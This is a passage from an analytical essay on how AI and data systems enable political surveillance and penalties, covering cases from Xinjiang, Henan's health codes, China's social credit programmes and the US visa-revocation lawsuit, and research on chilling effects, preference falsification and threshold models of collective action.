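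Sales claims are a poor guide to what the police can do. Kang found a 2008 Cisco sales presentation claiming that its products could identify over 90% of the online material of Falun Gong, a banned religious movement. After the 2009 riots, IBM pitched its technology to Chinese officials as a way to stop problems before they happened. Human Rights Watch found facial recognition code for logging in to a police app, but it didn't work, so finding code in an app doesn't prove that anyone uses it. Former residents' accounts of alarms at checkpoints are much better evidence that the alerts worked. The Xinjiang government says that it uses surveillance against terrorism and crime and doesn't target any ethnic group.

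### The platform since 2019

The platform appears to have outlasted the camps that made it notorious. In *Hardwired Repression*, a report for the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) says that the authorities gradually wound down the most visible internment camps around 2019 and 2020, moved towards forced labour, and still process surveillance data through the platform. Sania and colleagues describe it as still expanding. Neither account shows the platform's inner workings in as much detail as the 2017 app did, so it is unclear whether the authorities have replaced its simple rules with more sophisticated ones.

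Kondi's own evidence comes mostly from government documents about data centres. In one contract, from October 2024, a vocational school in Xinjiang ordered a system costing about $113,000, with 15 face-recognition terminals for its canteen and buildings. Each terminal can store 50,000 faces and identify one in under 0.2 seconds. If a student misses curfew, the system is supposed to send an alert with the student's photo and details. The contract shows how cheap such a system has become, but not how well it works.

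### Number plates and faces in democracies

Parts of the same process exist in democracies too. Flock Safety, a private American company, supplies cameras that read number plates in more than 6,000 US cities, according to Sania and colleagues. Businesses and homeowners' associations buy many of the cameras and own the data, which they can share informally with the police. Police can also check plates against national databases, some of which are reportedly out of date. In Britain, 13 police forces use vans with live facial recognition, and officers have wide discretion over when to use it because no dedicated law covers the technology.

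These systems are in use, so the evidence for them is better than marketing claims. It shows that a democracy can collect and link records on a large scale, but not that its police are looking for dissenters. Sania and colleagues worry that it would be hard to tell if they were. Police who search Flock's data have to log a reason, but investigations have found entries too vague for a useful audit, and the company can't detect when a user abuses the system. When the logged reason is vague, a search for cars parked near a protest could look much the same as a search for a stolen car.

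## How penalties reach people who do not conform

Finding an objector changes little unless something unpleasant then happens to her. Economists usually measure a threat of this kind by its expected cost:

expected cost = probability of detection × size of penalty

Suppose a government fines people for criticising it online. If it catches one critic in a thousand and fines her $10,000, the expected fine is 0.001 × $10,000 = $10 per critic. If it catches half of all critics and fines them $20 each, the expected fine is 0.5 × $20, which is also $10. A government that gets much better at detection can therefore replace a large fine with a small one and, in theory, deter people equally well.

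### Why mild penalties can be enough

This assumes that people are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about their average loss, but most people are not. Suppose a woman has $20,000 in savings and minds losing each dollar more the fewer she has left. Under logarithmic utility, a standard model of this, she would pay about $14 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10,000, but only about $10 to avoid an even chance of losing $20, so the rare, harsh fine deters her more. The government could match that deterrent by raising the small fine to about $28, so the argument still holds. Some people also ignore one-in-a-thousand risks altogether, and for them the small fine may be the better deterrent.

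Rulers have other reasons to prefer mild penalties. Long sentences require prisons, guards and usually some kind of trial. A famous prisoner can also inspire protests, while few people would protest over a $20 fine. And an official who would balk at jailing her neighbour may be willing to fine him.

Frequent penalties are also harder to forget. Suppose one system imposes rare, large fines and another imposes frequent, small ones, and someone who posts criticism every week for a year loses $520 on average under either. She has about a 95% chance of never paying a fine under the first system, but under the second she pays about 26 times, and so do the other critics she knows.

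The formula leaves out what people gain by objecting. A committed dissident may willingly pay $20 a week for her cause. Mild penalties probably work best on people who only half want to object, and a government can reserve prison for those who are more committed.

### What a person can lose

Governments and companies control many things that people need every day, and people often have to pass a computerized identity check to get them. A ticketing system could turn away 16,000 flagged people a day, more than officials could ever visit in person.

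Travel is probably the easiest thing to withhold. The police need men to grab the Yangs to keep them from reaching Beijing, but they wouldn't if the railway's computers blocked the family from buying tickets. Online accounts are nearly as easy to withhold. The Chinese app WeChat handles both messages and payments, so a user who loses her account may lose touch with her friends and be unable to buy lunch.

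Democracies can also cut people off from their money. In February 2022 the Canadian government used emergency powers to make banks freeze, without a court order, the accounts of people involved in truckers' blockades. A federal judge later ruled that the government had acted unlawfully. The freezes didn't depend on AI, but they show how quickly a state can use banks against protesters.

Losing work, benefits or the right to live somewhere is usually a heavier penalty. A foreign student whose visa ends may lose her degree, job and home at once. The threat of losing benefits would be much stronger in the future Hadshar describes, where most people live on them.

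Authorities can also penalise a person's relatives. Police in Xinjiang, for example, investigate people because of a family member's phone. A man who would accept losing his own job may keep quiet to protect his sister's job. His sister also has a reason to talk him out of protesting, which leaves the authorities with less enforcement to do.

Many of these penalties rely on records that officials collected for ordinary purposes. Sania and colleagues list the use of administrative data for policing and political punishment as one of the features that make AI systems useful for authoritarian ends, and they find such features in both democracies and autocracies. Officials may therefore be able to introduce a new penalty by adding a rule about whom to refuse, without new equipment.

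### Red codes in Henan

During the pandemic, China gave each person a health code, typically green, yellow or red, that was supposed to reflect the risk of infection. The colour could determine whether someone was allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home.

In 2022 a corruption scandal set off a run on rural banks in Henan province, and depositors wanted to travel there to protest. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how local officials reportedly stopped them by remotely turning their health codes red. The officials could do this even to depositors who had not been near an infected person, because they needed only a list of the depositors and access to the health code system.

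A red code is mild compared with prison, and it has the advantage for officials of looking like a medical measure. Officials who arrest a depositor have to accuse him of something, but they can change his code without an accusation and leave him with no official to dispute it with. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that people with red codes often had no clear explanation and no workable appeal. Officials also imposed the penalty before the protest, so it made protesting physically harder as well as frightening people.

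AI seems to have contributed little to the decisive step in this case, which Anastasopoulos and Lian discuss as an example of AI-enforced control. Changing the colour beside a list of names is a simple database edit. It was effective because stations and public buildings all over the country already checked the codes. When China dropped most of these checks in December 2022, a red code lost most of its power. Iran's use of street cameras to identify women who break its dress code depends much more on AI.

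### What China's social credit systems do

In China, "social credit" is a loose name for several separate programmes, many of which deal with companies that cheat customers, evade taxes or sell unsafe food. There is no single national score that follows every citizen and decides what they may do, although foreign accounts often describe one. Sania and colleagues also mention social credit in passing as a mass surveillance system for scoring behaviour.

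The programme with the most serious effect on individuals is a blacklist of people whom a court has found in breach of a judgment, usually for not paying a debt. Until they comply, they can't buy plane or high-speed rail tickets, among other things. People get onto the list through a court case, not for jaywalking or buying too many video games, and it doesn't give them a score.

Some Chinese cities have run trials that do award points. Rongcheng, on the east coast, started residents at 1,000 and adjusted the total for things like volunteering and traffic offences. These schemes vary, and many mostly offer small rewards. Foreign reports often confuse the government's programmes with Sesame Credit, an optional commercial score from the payments company Ant Group. The risk scores in Xinjiang belonged to a separate security campaign.

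The blacklist can still harm dissenters. The journalist Liu Hu lost a defamation case over something he had posted, and in 2017 he found that he couldn't buy a plane ticket. If courts punish criticism as defamation, a blacklist for people who ignore court orders can become a travel ban for critics. Enforcing the ban takes very little AI, because the railway only has to compare an identity number with a list.

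### Foreign students and scholars in the United States

In January 2025 President Trump signed executive orders against terrorism and antisemitism. In a fact sheet issued with one of them, the administration told foreign residents who had joined "pro-jihadist" protests that it would find and deport them. That March, the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials, arguing that the government was deporting people for pro-Palestinian speech.

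After a nine-day trial, Judge William Young's *Deportation Ruling* (2025) traced how officials had chosen their targets. In early March 2025, leaders at the Department of Homeland Security told Peter Hatch, who ran an intelligence office there, to review more than 5,000 names on Canary Mission, a website that lists people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel or Jews. Hatch estimated that a small group of analysts would take six months, which was too slow, so he brought in more from units working on terrorism, cybercrime and trade. The analysts wrote reports on fewer than 5% of the names.

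Other officials in the department then referred people to the State Department. The official in charge approved every referral that reached him, according to the AAUP's *Plaintiffs-Appellees’/Cross-Appellants’ Principal and Response Brief* (2026). John Armstrong, a senior consular official, could cancel visas himself, but for permanent residents he made a recommendation to Rubio.

The process could take only days. Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident, was prominent in the protests at Columbia University. The department issued its report on him on 6 March and referred him on 7 March. On 8 March Rubio declared him deportable and agents arrested him.

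Rubio relied on a law that allows the Secretary of State to deport people whose presence could seriously harm foreign policy. The law generally protects people whose speech would be lawful in the United States, but the Secretary can override this by personally deciding that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake. Armstrong told Rubio that he knew of no earlier case of a Secretary using this power, and warned that the courts might examine it closely.

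On 30 September 2025 Young ruled that the officials had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He found that they meant "to target a few for speaking out" and frighten others into silence. If so, the policy was much closer to the $10,000 fine than to the $20 one, because most foreign protesters were never arrested, but those who were could lose their home and career. Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University, spent six weeks in detention. She can't get those weeks back by winning in court, so a penalty may deter people even if judges later reject it.

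### What part AI played

On the day the department issued its report on Khalil, Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (2025) described a new programme called "Catch and Revoke". Senior State Department officials said it would include AI-assisted reviews of the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. One official argued that it would be negligent to ignore public information when AI could help examine it.

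This is good evidence of what the government planned, but it doesn't show that AI picked out Khalil or anyone else. In Young's account, most of the names came from a website, and human analysts investigated them. FedScoop's *State, DHS sued by union groups over AI-fueled surveillance programs* describes a separate lawsuit in which a group of unions alleges that the government uses AI to monitor foreigners' opinions online.

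AI could still have removed the delay that worried Hatch. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per account for a different but probably harder search. At that price, checking 5,000 names would cost $5,000 to $20,000, without taking anyone off terrorism cases. The government could then afford to check every foreign student, and might quietly cancel visas instead of making a few public arrests.

Faster reading wouldn't improve the judgments. Armstrong testified that he had received no guidance on what counts as antisemitism, and he called it "a dodge" to claim that someone could oppose Israel without opposing Jews. An AI system instructed to follow his view would apply it to everyone, far more consistently than analysts who disagreed with one another.

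### The government's case and the appeals

The government denies that it had a policy of deporting people for their opinions. At trial, Justice Department lawyer William Kanellis called the policy a product of the plaintiffs' imagination, NewsNation reported in *Judge finds Trump policy targeting pro-Palestinian campus activists unlawful*. Immigration officials testified that they had followed the rules. The government also argued, in a filing reported by The Harvard Crimson, that the First Amendment applies to foreigners but doesn't protect them as fully as it protects citizens.

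In remarks carried by the Washington Examiner, Rubio said that the United States would refuse a visa to an applicant who announced plans to stir up antisemitism and shut down universities. He argued that it should therefore be free to remove someone who does so after arriving. Armstrong said that mistakes in this work could lead to another 9/11.

Rubio's argument is reasonable for a visitor who attacks people or blocks them from their classes. Homeland Security's report on one permanent resident, Yunseo Chung, listed charges of trespass and obstruction from a protest the day before. But Young found that officials had treated protests and even opinion articles as support for terrorism. The argument is much weaker in those cases, because it would let a government remove any foreigner whose opinions it would have disliked at the border.

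In January 2026 Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside, but he didn't issue the injunction that the plaintiffs had requested. He also ruled that if the government changed the immigration status of a member of either association who met certain conditions, courts would presume that it was retaliating. An appeals court has suspended that protection, according to the Knight Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers.

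Both sides appealed. *Government's Response and Reply* (2026), which the U.S. government filed on 29 October, completed the written arguments, but no hearing date has been set. Khalil's own case has gone less well. In January 2026 a different appeals court ruled that a judge who had ordered his release lacked the authority to do so until the immigration courts had finished, as the Associated Press reported in *Judge warns Trump administration from changing plaintiffs immigration status in First* (2026). The court didn't decide whether the government may deport him for his views.

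In August 2026 another federal judge, Noël Wise, ruled for Stanford University's student newspaper, some of whose foreign writers had quit or withdrawn articles out of fear. The government has appealed that decision too, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Trump admin reignites court battle over student deportations based on speech*. Wise relied largely on Young's findings, according to CBS News's *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, federal judge rules*, so the second ruling adds less support than an independent one would.

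### When every gatekeeper uses the same system

The harm from a blacklist depends heavily on how many organisations share it. Canary Mission's list mattered because the government used it. If only one employer had consulted it, the people on it could have applied elsewhere.

Someone might apply to ten employers, each of which rejects her with probability 0.3. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her, leaving her with nowhere to work, is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 6 in a million. If all ten use the same system and it gives them all the same answer, the chance is 30%, or 300,000 in a million. The average applicant receives three rejections in both cases, so no single employer would notice that anything had changed.

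Real employers fall somewhere in between, because they read the same CV and often want similar things. Shared rejection can also be desirable. If a surgeon has repeatedly operated drunk, every hospital should turn him away, and medical licensing exists partly to make sure they do. A shared system may also be more accurate than ten hurried managers, and a successful appeal could correct its mistake everywhere at once.

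In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer usually doesn't wrong the applicant in any special way. An applicant rejected for a silly reason can go elsewhere. But when many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, the silly reason can shut someone out of a whole field. Creel and Hellman think this is a serious moral wrong even if the algorithm doesn't discriminate against any familiar group.

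Their argument is stronger when applied to politics. Under the expected-cost formula, losing one job over a political flag is a fairly small penalty. If the same flag reaches every employer, bank and landlord, a person can lose her career and her home, although each of them has turned away only one applicant. She also loses the shelter that Tocqueville thought dissenters needed, because other employers will reject her too.

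If five of the ten employers use one supplier's system and five use another's, and the two systems make independent decisions, the chance that all ten reject an applicant falls from 30% to 9%. With three independent systems it is 2.7%. But systems from different suppliers may not decide independently. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues compared how often several systems all failed the same individual with how often this would happen by chance. They call the excess outcome homogenisation, and found that training systems on the same data reliably increased it. Their results for systems built on the same underlying AI model were more mixed. An applicant could therefore be rejected by all ten employers, even if each used a different supplier, because the suppliers had all bought the same records about her.

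## How being watched changes what individuals say

Some foreign writers at Stanford's student newspaper withdrew their articles out of fear, so the government never had to act against those articles. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech or conduct because they fear being watched or punished. AI could spread the effect by making far more people feel watched. How many of them would fall silent depends partly on why people hold back.

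### Fear, privacy and fitting in

A nurse who is about to post online that her hospital is dangerously short of staff may stop because she could lose her job or face a lawsuit. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave this kind of explanation in 1978, arguing that laws are often vague and courts make mistakes, so cautious people avoid even lawful acts that might get them into trouble.

The nurse may instead be confident that nobody will punish her, but dislike the idea of a company or government agency keeping her post for purposes she can't foresee. Daniel Solove, who writes on privacy law, compares this feeling to that of Joseph K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who can't find out what is in the file on him.

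A person may decide not to post something because none of her colleagues post such things and she doesn't want to be the odd one out. Jonathon Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, argues that this wish to fit in matters most, and that legal and privacy worries are secondary. People who are unsure whether something is allowed, or whether anyone is watching, go by what others do and what others say is right. Monitoring adds to the pressure because somebody is more likely to notice if they don't conform.

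Penney draws on an experiment from the 1930s by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. In a dark room, a still point of light seems to move. People who judged the distance alone gave varying answers, but people who called out their answers in groups of three tended to agree. They stuck to the group's answer when Sherif later tested them alone. If the nurse reacted like this, she might come to believe that her hospital had enough staff, which goes further than preference falsification. But she is probably harder to sway, because she has much better evidence about her own ward than anyone had about the light.

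### What the conformity theory predicts

Penney's theory differs most clearly from a fear-only account when the threat stays the same but other people's apparent opinions change. If Penney is right, the nurse will speak more freely in a hospital where everybody complains, even if the risk of a lawsuit is the same, whereas her colleagues' opinions shouldn't matter if she fears only a lawsuit.

He also expects people under surveillance to say approved things, not just go quiet. Fear can explain this too in some places. In Xinjiang, officers can report people for not socialising with their neighbours, so keeping to oneself may be dangerous. But Kaminski and Witnov's *The Conforming Effect* reviews evidence that people under surveillance move towards what they take to be the group's norms even when they don't realise it, which is harder to explain by calculated fear.

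Citron and Penney (2019) argue in *When Law Frees Us to Speak* that law can also encourage speech, because laws against online abuse can change what society regards as acceptable and so help victims return to public debate. This is a weaker test of the theory, since victims might return simply because they expected less abuse.

Another prediction is that more personal threats silence people more. In a survey published in 2017, Penney asked internet users how they would react to a vague new law on online speech, to monitoring by the government or a company, and to a legal threat addressed to them personally. The law had the least effect and the personal threat had the most. Penney drew a rising "chilling effects curve" through the results and suggested using it to predict reactions elsewhere.

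The ranking is plausible, but the curve adds little because it covers only three levels of personalisation, and a quadratic curve can pass exactly through any three averages. A personal threat also makes punishment more likely, so an explanation based only on fear predicts the same ranking.

Penney developed the theory into a book, *Chilling Effects* (2025), which gives four causes of chilling effects. Chen's *Book review* (2026) lists them as observation, uncertainty, personalisation and power. AI could increase observation and personalisation very cheaply. The same system that detected the nurse's post could send her a warning that quoted it.

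Uncertainty has been part of the theory of surveillance since the late eighteenth century, when the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison called the panopticon. Its cells formed a ring around a central tower. Prisoners could always see the tower but never knew whether a guard was looking, so they had to behave as if one was. Michel Foucault, in *Discipline and Punish* (1975), used the design as a model of modern power, in which people who might be watched at any moment start to police themselves. Bentham needed the uncertainty because a few guards couldn't watch everyone. AI might be able to watch everyone, but people could still be unsure what the watcher objects to, especially if the list of suspects keeps changing, as it did for Alim in Xinjiang.

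### Disagreeing with a group

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth in length. Six to eight of his assistants, posing as participants, answered aloud first, and in some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 real subjects also answered wrongly in about 37% of those rounds, although the right answer was obvious.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's line-judging experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern, each of whom sat with five assistants. The error rate was 33% when the assistants gave wrong answers, and it fell to 25% among people who earned a Swiss franc for each right answer. Almost nobody made a mistake when the assistants answered correctly, so the subjects could see the lines well enough.

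Franzen and Mader then asked five political questions. When the assistants said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72% of the subjects agreed, compared with 29% when the assistants said the opposite. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. This isn't directly comparable with the slightly lower figure from the line task, because nobody answered the political questions alone. The gap combines the effect of one group pushing subjects towards "yes" and another towards "no", so each group may have changed only about half as many answers as the gap suggests.

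The Bern subjects were mostly young, didn't know the assistants, and may never have thought much about the power of trade unions. In a smaller experiment somewhat closer to real politics, *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, Mallinson and Hatemi (2018) had people discuss a local political issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes. Afterwards 38% changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who only read information that contradicted it. The experiment had only 58 participants, and some of those who changed their minds may have been persuaded by a good argument rather than by pressure to conform.

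Mallinson and Hatemi also mention that other researchers got mixed results when they repeated Asch's experiment with a more ambiguous task. This counts somewhat against Penney's expectation that people conform more when they are unsure. But Asch's basic finding has been replicated in several countries, and it supports Penney's view that people will conform even if nobody threatens them. It also gives some reason for optimism, since roughly two thirds of the answers were still correct when the rest of the group unanimously gave the wrong one.

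### Reading and searching after the Snowden disclosures

Judges and lawyers often take chilling effects for granted, and the legal scholar Bedi complains that very little research has tested whether they exist. In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was monitoring the internet on a huge scale, which gave researchers a chance to test this.

In his article *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) tracked views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on topics related to terrorism, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, for 32 months. Average monthly views fell 19% after the Snowden disclosures, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million. He then fitted trend lines to see whether readers had left suddenly and whether they came back. The results depend heavily on the article about Hamas, which drew very large numbers of readers during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and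 July 2014.

| | All 48 articles | Without the Hamas article |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate fall in monthly views | 995,085 (34%) | 693,617 (24%) |
| Trend after the disclosures | Still rising slightly | Falling by about 26,000 views a month |

The evidence for a lasting effect depends on leaving out the Hamas article, though that is reasonable because the wars had nothing to do with the NSA. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by 15% at the time of the disclosures, so only about 9 of the 24 percentage points are specific to terrorism. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have exaggerated even that difference by raising interest in terrorism just before the fall.

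Another possibility is that the Snowden story distracted people from terrorism, as an article reposted by Strategic Study India (2016) suggests. But page views fell further for topics that Penney's 415 raters considered especially private, according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016). Distraction alone would not obviously explain this.

The economist Catherine Tucker and Alex Marthews, who runs a digital rights group, studied Google searches over the same period. Their study covered 282 search terms in eleven countries, according to the abstract posted by The Living Library. Vice reports that nearly 6,000 people helped rate how likely terms were to embarrass them or get them into trouble, and that Tucker had not expected to find an effect.

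Tucker reported in Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* that US searches for terms that raters thought might get them into trouble with the government fell by about 5%. People in America's ten largest trading partners also searched less for personal terms such as "eating disorder". People have little reason to fear arrest for having an eating disorder, so this result fits a loss of privacy better than a fear of punishment.

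The findings outside the United States seem less secure. *Who's afraid of the NSA?*, a May 2014 post on the statistics blog StatsChat, described the research as showing a small change in the United States but none in other countries. A later version of the research, which Penney cites, found a fall of about 4% across 41 countries. The Wikipedia and Google figures don't track individuals, so they can't show whether a person gave up on a topic or looked it up elsewhere.

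### Reminders, publicity and AI

Experiments can separate the effect of surveillance from the effect of news coverage by controlling who is reminded of surveillance. In one that Penney cites, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) showed some participants terms of agreement which reminded them that their online activities could be monitored. She then asked participants how willing they were to express political opinions on Facebook. The reminder made people less willing if they thought their opinions were outside the mainstream. This fits Penney's theory well, since participants' reactions depended on what they thought others believed. But Stoycheff measured what a few hundred people said they would do, and it is easier to report being willing to express an opinion than to express it.

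The watcher can also be the general public. Morales and Samahita (2025), in *Conformity and Silence*, asked Americans for their views on gender and race in 2021 and 2023, and whether they would publish those views online. Participants with progressive views were more willing to publish. Participants who knew their answers might become public expressed less conservative views. They may have feared a backlash or just wanted to fit in, and these motives are hard to separate when the penalty is other people's disapproval.

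People also adapt to how they think an AI will judge them. In *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025), Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse found that people who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less emotional than people who expected a human assessor. A citizen who believes that software scans her messages might similarly avoid harmless jokes or topics because she wrongly guesses that it would flag them.

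AI monitoring can also provoke people to object. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (2024), Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek found that people felt less free when an algorithm monitored them than when a person did, and they criticised the monitoring more. The participants could complain safely, however, unlike people living under an AI-equipped secret police.

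Much less is known about whether people censor themselves with chatbots. The stakes may be higher than with a search engine, because people often tell a chatbot why they are asking. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice about asylum may describe what she did and whom she is afraid of, while a search for "asylum rules" would reveal only her interest in the subject. A 5% fall in Google searches is a poor guide to how she would react if she thought the government could read the conversation.

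### Why some people go quiet and others don't

The expected-cost formula for penalties can be extended to cover all three explanations. A person speaks, or reads something sensitive, if:

value of doing it > (probability of punishment × penalty) + cost of lost privacy + cost of standing out

Suppose an idle reader would get 10 cents' worth of enjoyment from an article about dirty bombs. If she thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that reading it will cause her $100,000 worth of trouble, the expected cost is also 10 cents, so even slight embarrassment would be enough to put her off. A journalist writing about nuclear terrorism gets far more out of the article and will read it anyway. Penney thinks people rarely calculate like this, but the example shows that even a tiny fear could explain the fall in Wikipedia traffic. The fall is therefore good evidence that people reacted to surveillance,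 but it doesn't help much in deciding which of the three explanations is right.

This also helps explain why the effects differ so much. Some searches are more embarrassing or suspicious than others, and people who care a lot about a subject will accept worse consequences. The threat also has to remain credible. Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* reports that monthly views of the Wikipedia articles Penney studied fell from 3.0 million just before the disclosures to under 2.0 million, then partly recovered and settled below 2.5 million after 14 months. Readers may have relaxed once they saw that nobody was going to prison for using Wikipedia. Some of the recovery may also have come from new readers who had paid little attention to Snowden.

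Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel, in *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (2020), found that prison deterred the Saudis who were jailed from continuing to dissent online, but did not deter their followers. This matches Penney's ranking, in which a personal threat has the strongest effect. The followers may have doubted that the government would bother to arrest them. AI could remove that doubt by making it easy to identify and warn each follower.

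### What Stasi informers left behind

Whether the effect of being watched fades matters less if surveillance does damage that continues after it ends. According to Marthews and Tucker's *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), even the Stasi kept files on only a little more than a third of East Germans, but people could not know which of their friends were informers.

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), by Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, compares East German districts where the Stasi recruited informers more heavily with districts where it recruited fewer. Places on either side of a district border were likely to be similar in other ways, so the paper compares those. After reunification, people in areas that had had more informers trusted each other and public institutions less, had lower incomes and were more likely to be unemployed.

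Comparing districts with more and fewer informers is much better than comparing East and West Germany, which differed in many other ways. The comparison could still mislead if districts with more informers were governed differently in other respects. Low trust also isn't the same as self-censorship, although somebody who distrusts her neighbours is less likely to tell them what she thinks of the government.

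AI surveillance might not damage trust between people in the way that human informers did. Many East Germans learned from their files that a friend or colleague had betrayed them, but a microphone can record people without a friend's involvement. Neighbours might even become closer if they shared a dislike of the machines. But if people couldn't tell whether software or a friend had reported them, they might still blame the friend.

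### From curious readers to dissidents

Most of this evidence comes from students and internet users in fairly free countries, who were likely to face little or no penalty for speaking. A dissident in an autocracy cares much more about speaking, so a vague reminder of surveillance may have no effect on her. But she also faces prison, or the loss of her relatives' jobs, and has good reason to believe the threat. Because these differences have opposite effects, we can't predict what she will do by scaling up the 5% fall in American searches.

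Studies of active dissidents miss everyone who has already given up. If surveillance silences nine out of ten critics, researchers who interview only the tenth will meet an unusually brave person and may wrongly conclude that surveillance doesn't deter criticism.

The results probably apply best to people who sympathise with a dissident but have never taken much of a risk themselves. Such a person might read a banned article or sign a petition if it seemed safe, but a small deterrent could be enough to stop her, as with the casual Wikipedia reader. Sympathisers usually far outnumber dissidents, and when they stay quiet, the dissidents look more isolated than they are.

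## How individual silence becomes apparent agreement

In May 1989 the East German government announced that 98.85% of voters had supported its candidates in local elections. Ten months later, in the first free parliamentary election, the renamed ruling party won 16.4%. Officials had falsified the 1989 count, so the gap overstates how many people had pretended to support the party. But most voters did hand in an unmarked ballot paper, which counted as a yes. They did so because anyone who went into the booth to cross out names attracted attention. They could also see their neighbours handing in unmarked papers.

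### Why a disliked government can look popular

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, gives a simple model of how people choose what to say in public:

value of a public position = social reward for taking it + satisfaction of being honest

The social reward for taking a position depends on how many other people take it. Kuran leaves out any benefit from changing the government, because one ordinary person's position has almost no effect on whether the government changes.

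Suppose, using made-up numbers, that publicly supporting a side earns a person 10 points multiplied by the share of people who publicly support it, and that complete honesty earns another 6. An engineer who privately opposes the government entirely gets 10 points for supporting it if everyone else does, and 6 for opposing it, so she supports it. If 20% of people openly oppose the government, she gets 8 points either way, and above 20% she switches. A colleague who wants change but has some reservations gets 4.5 honesty points for opposing the government and 1.5 for supporting it, so he switches only above 35%. If the government takes 2 points from anyone who openly opposes it, her threshold rises to 30% and his to 45%.

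Suppose that every citizen opposes the government as much as the engineer does. Each is waiting for 20% of the others to act first, so nobody acts, and a government with no sincere supporters appears to have unanimous support. Kuran concludes that discontent can't start a revolution by itself. He cites research finding that collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960 didn't rise and fall with popular discontent.

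The same citizens could abandon the government within days if something convinced them that more than 20% had already done so. Kuran thinks this is why revolutions surprise even people with excellent information. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against him, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

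Kuran attributes much of the Iranian collapse to an easing of repression. The Shah had given the press more freedom and allowed some open trials, partly to avoid seeming to give in to American pressure over human rights. These measures were popular, but they also made it safer to criticise him and easier for his critics to notice one another.

### Leipzig in the autumn of 1989

The Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany, grew from several thousand people in late September 1989 to about 70,000 on 9 October and a few hundred thousand by the end of the month, though estimates vary. The New York Review of Books reports that the state had mobilised 8,000 security men for 9 October. They let the march go ahead. According to *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, by Karl-Dieter Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern, no group had organised the march. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

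Somebody who wouldn't march with 5,000 others might well march with 70,000, because the police can't arrest them all. Dale's *Who were 'the people'?* quotes a protester who walked into the crowd alone and began to shout its slogan, quietly at first and then at full volume, without fear of the police nearby. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran argues that East Europeans had misled everyone, including themselves, by hiding how much they disliked their governments. This had made the governments look invincible.

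The size of the crowds can't be the whole explanation, however. The crowds in Beijing had also been enormous, and Chinese soldiers had killed protesters there that June. East Germans had reasons to expect better, because Mikhail Gorbachev was unwilling to send Soviet troops to rescue their government and Hungary had opened its border with Austria. The Nation's *History Didn't Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* stresses that marches in Hungary and Solidarity's election victory in Poland encouraged East Germans. These events fit Kuran's model, because they made the opposition look stronger and the likely penalty smaller. But they also mean that hidden discontent alone doesn't explain why the collapse came in 1989 and not ten years earlier.

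Not everybody had been silent until then. Kopstein argues in *Workers' resistance and the demise of East Germany* that workers had resisted for decades in everyday ways, usually without making political demands. A model in which people either support or oppose the government leaves out the worker who attends the May Day parade and then does as little as possible at the factory.

### A hundred people in a square

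A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. The engineer's threshold was 20%. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) uses riots to show how much a crowd's behavior can depend on exactly how its members' thresholds vary.

Mark Granovetter's 1978 paper "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" describes 100 people milling around in a square. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join in. The two of them bring in the third, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

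If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the person with a threshold of 0 would still break a window, but nobody would join in. If the person with a threshold of 0 had a threshold of 1, nobody would break a window.

| Thresholds in the crowd | Average threshold | People who riot |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 49.50 | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | 49.51 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 49.51 | 0 |
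| 1 for everybody | 1.00 | 0 |

The last crowd comes from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020). Its members are far keener to riot than those in any other crowd in the table, but each is waiting for somebody else to start. A reporter who saw these four crowds would probably describe the first as radicals and the last as law-abiding citizens.

Granovetter found similar sensitivity when thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25 instead of being evenly spaced. About six people rioted when the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary, was just below 12.2, but nearly everyone did when it was just above that.

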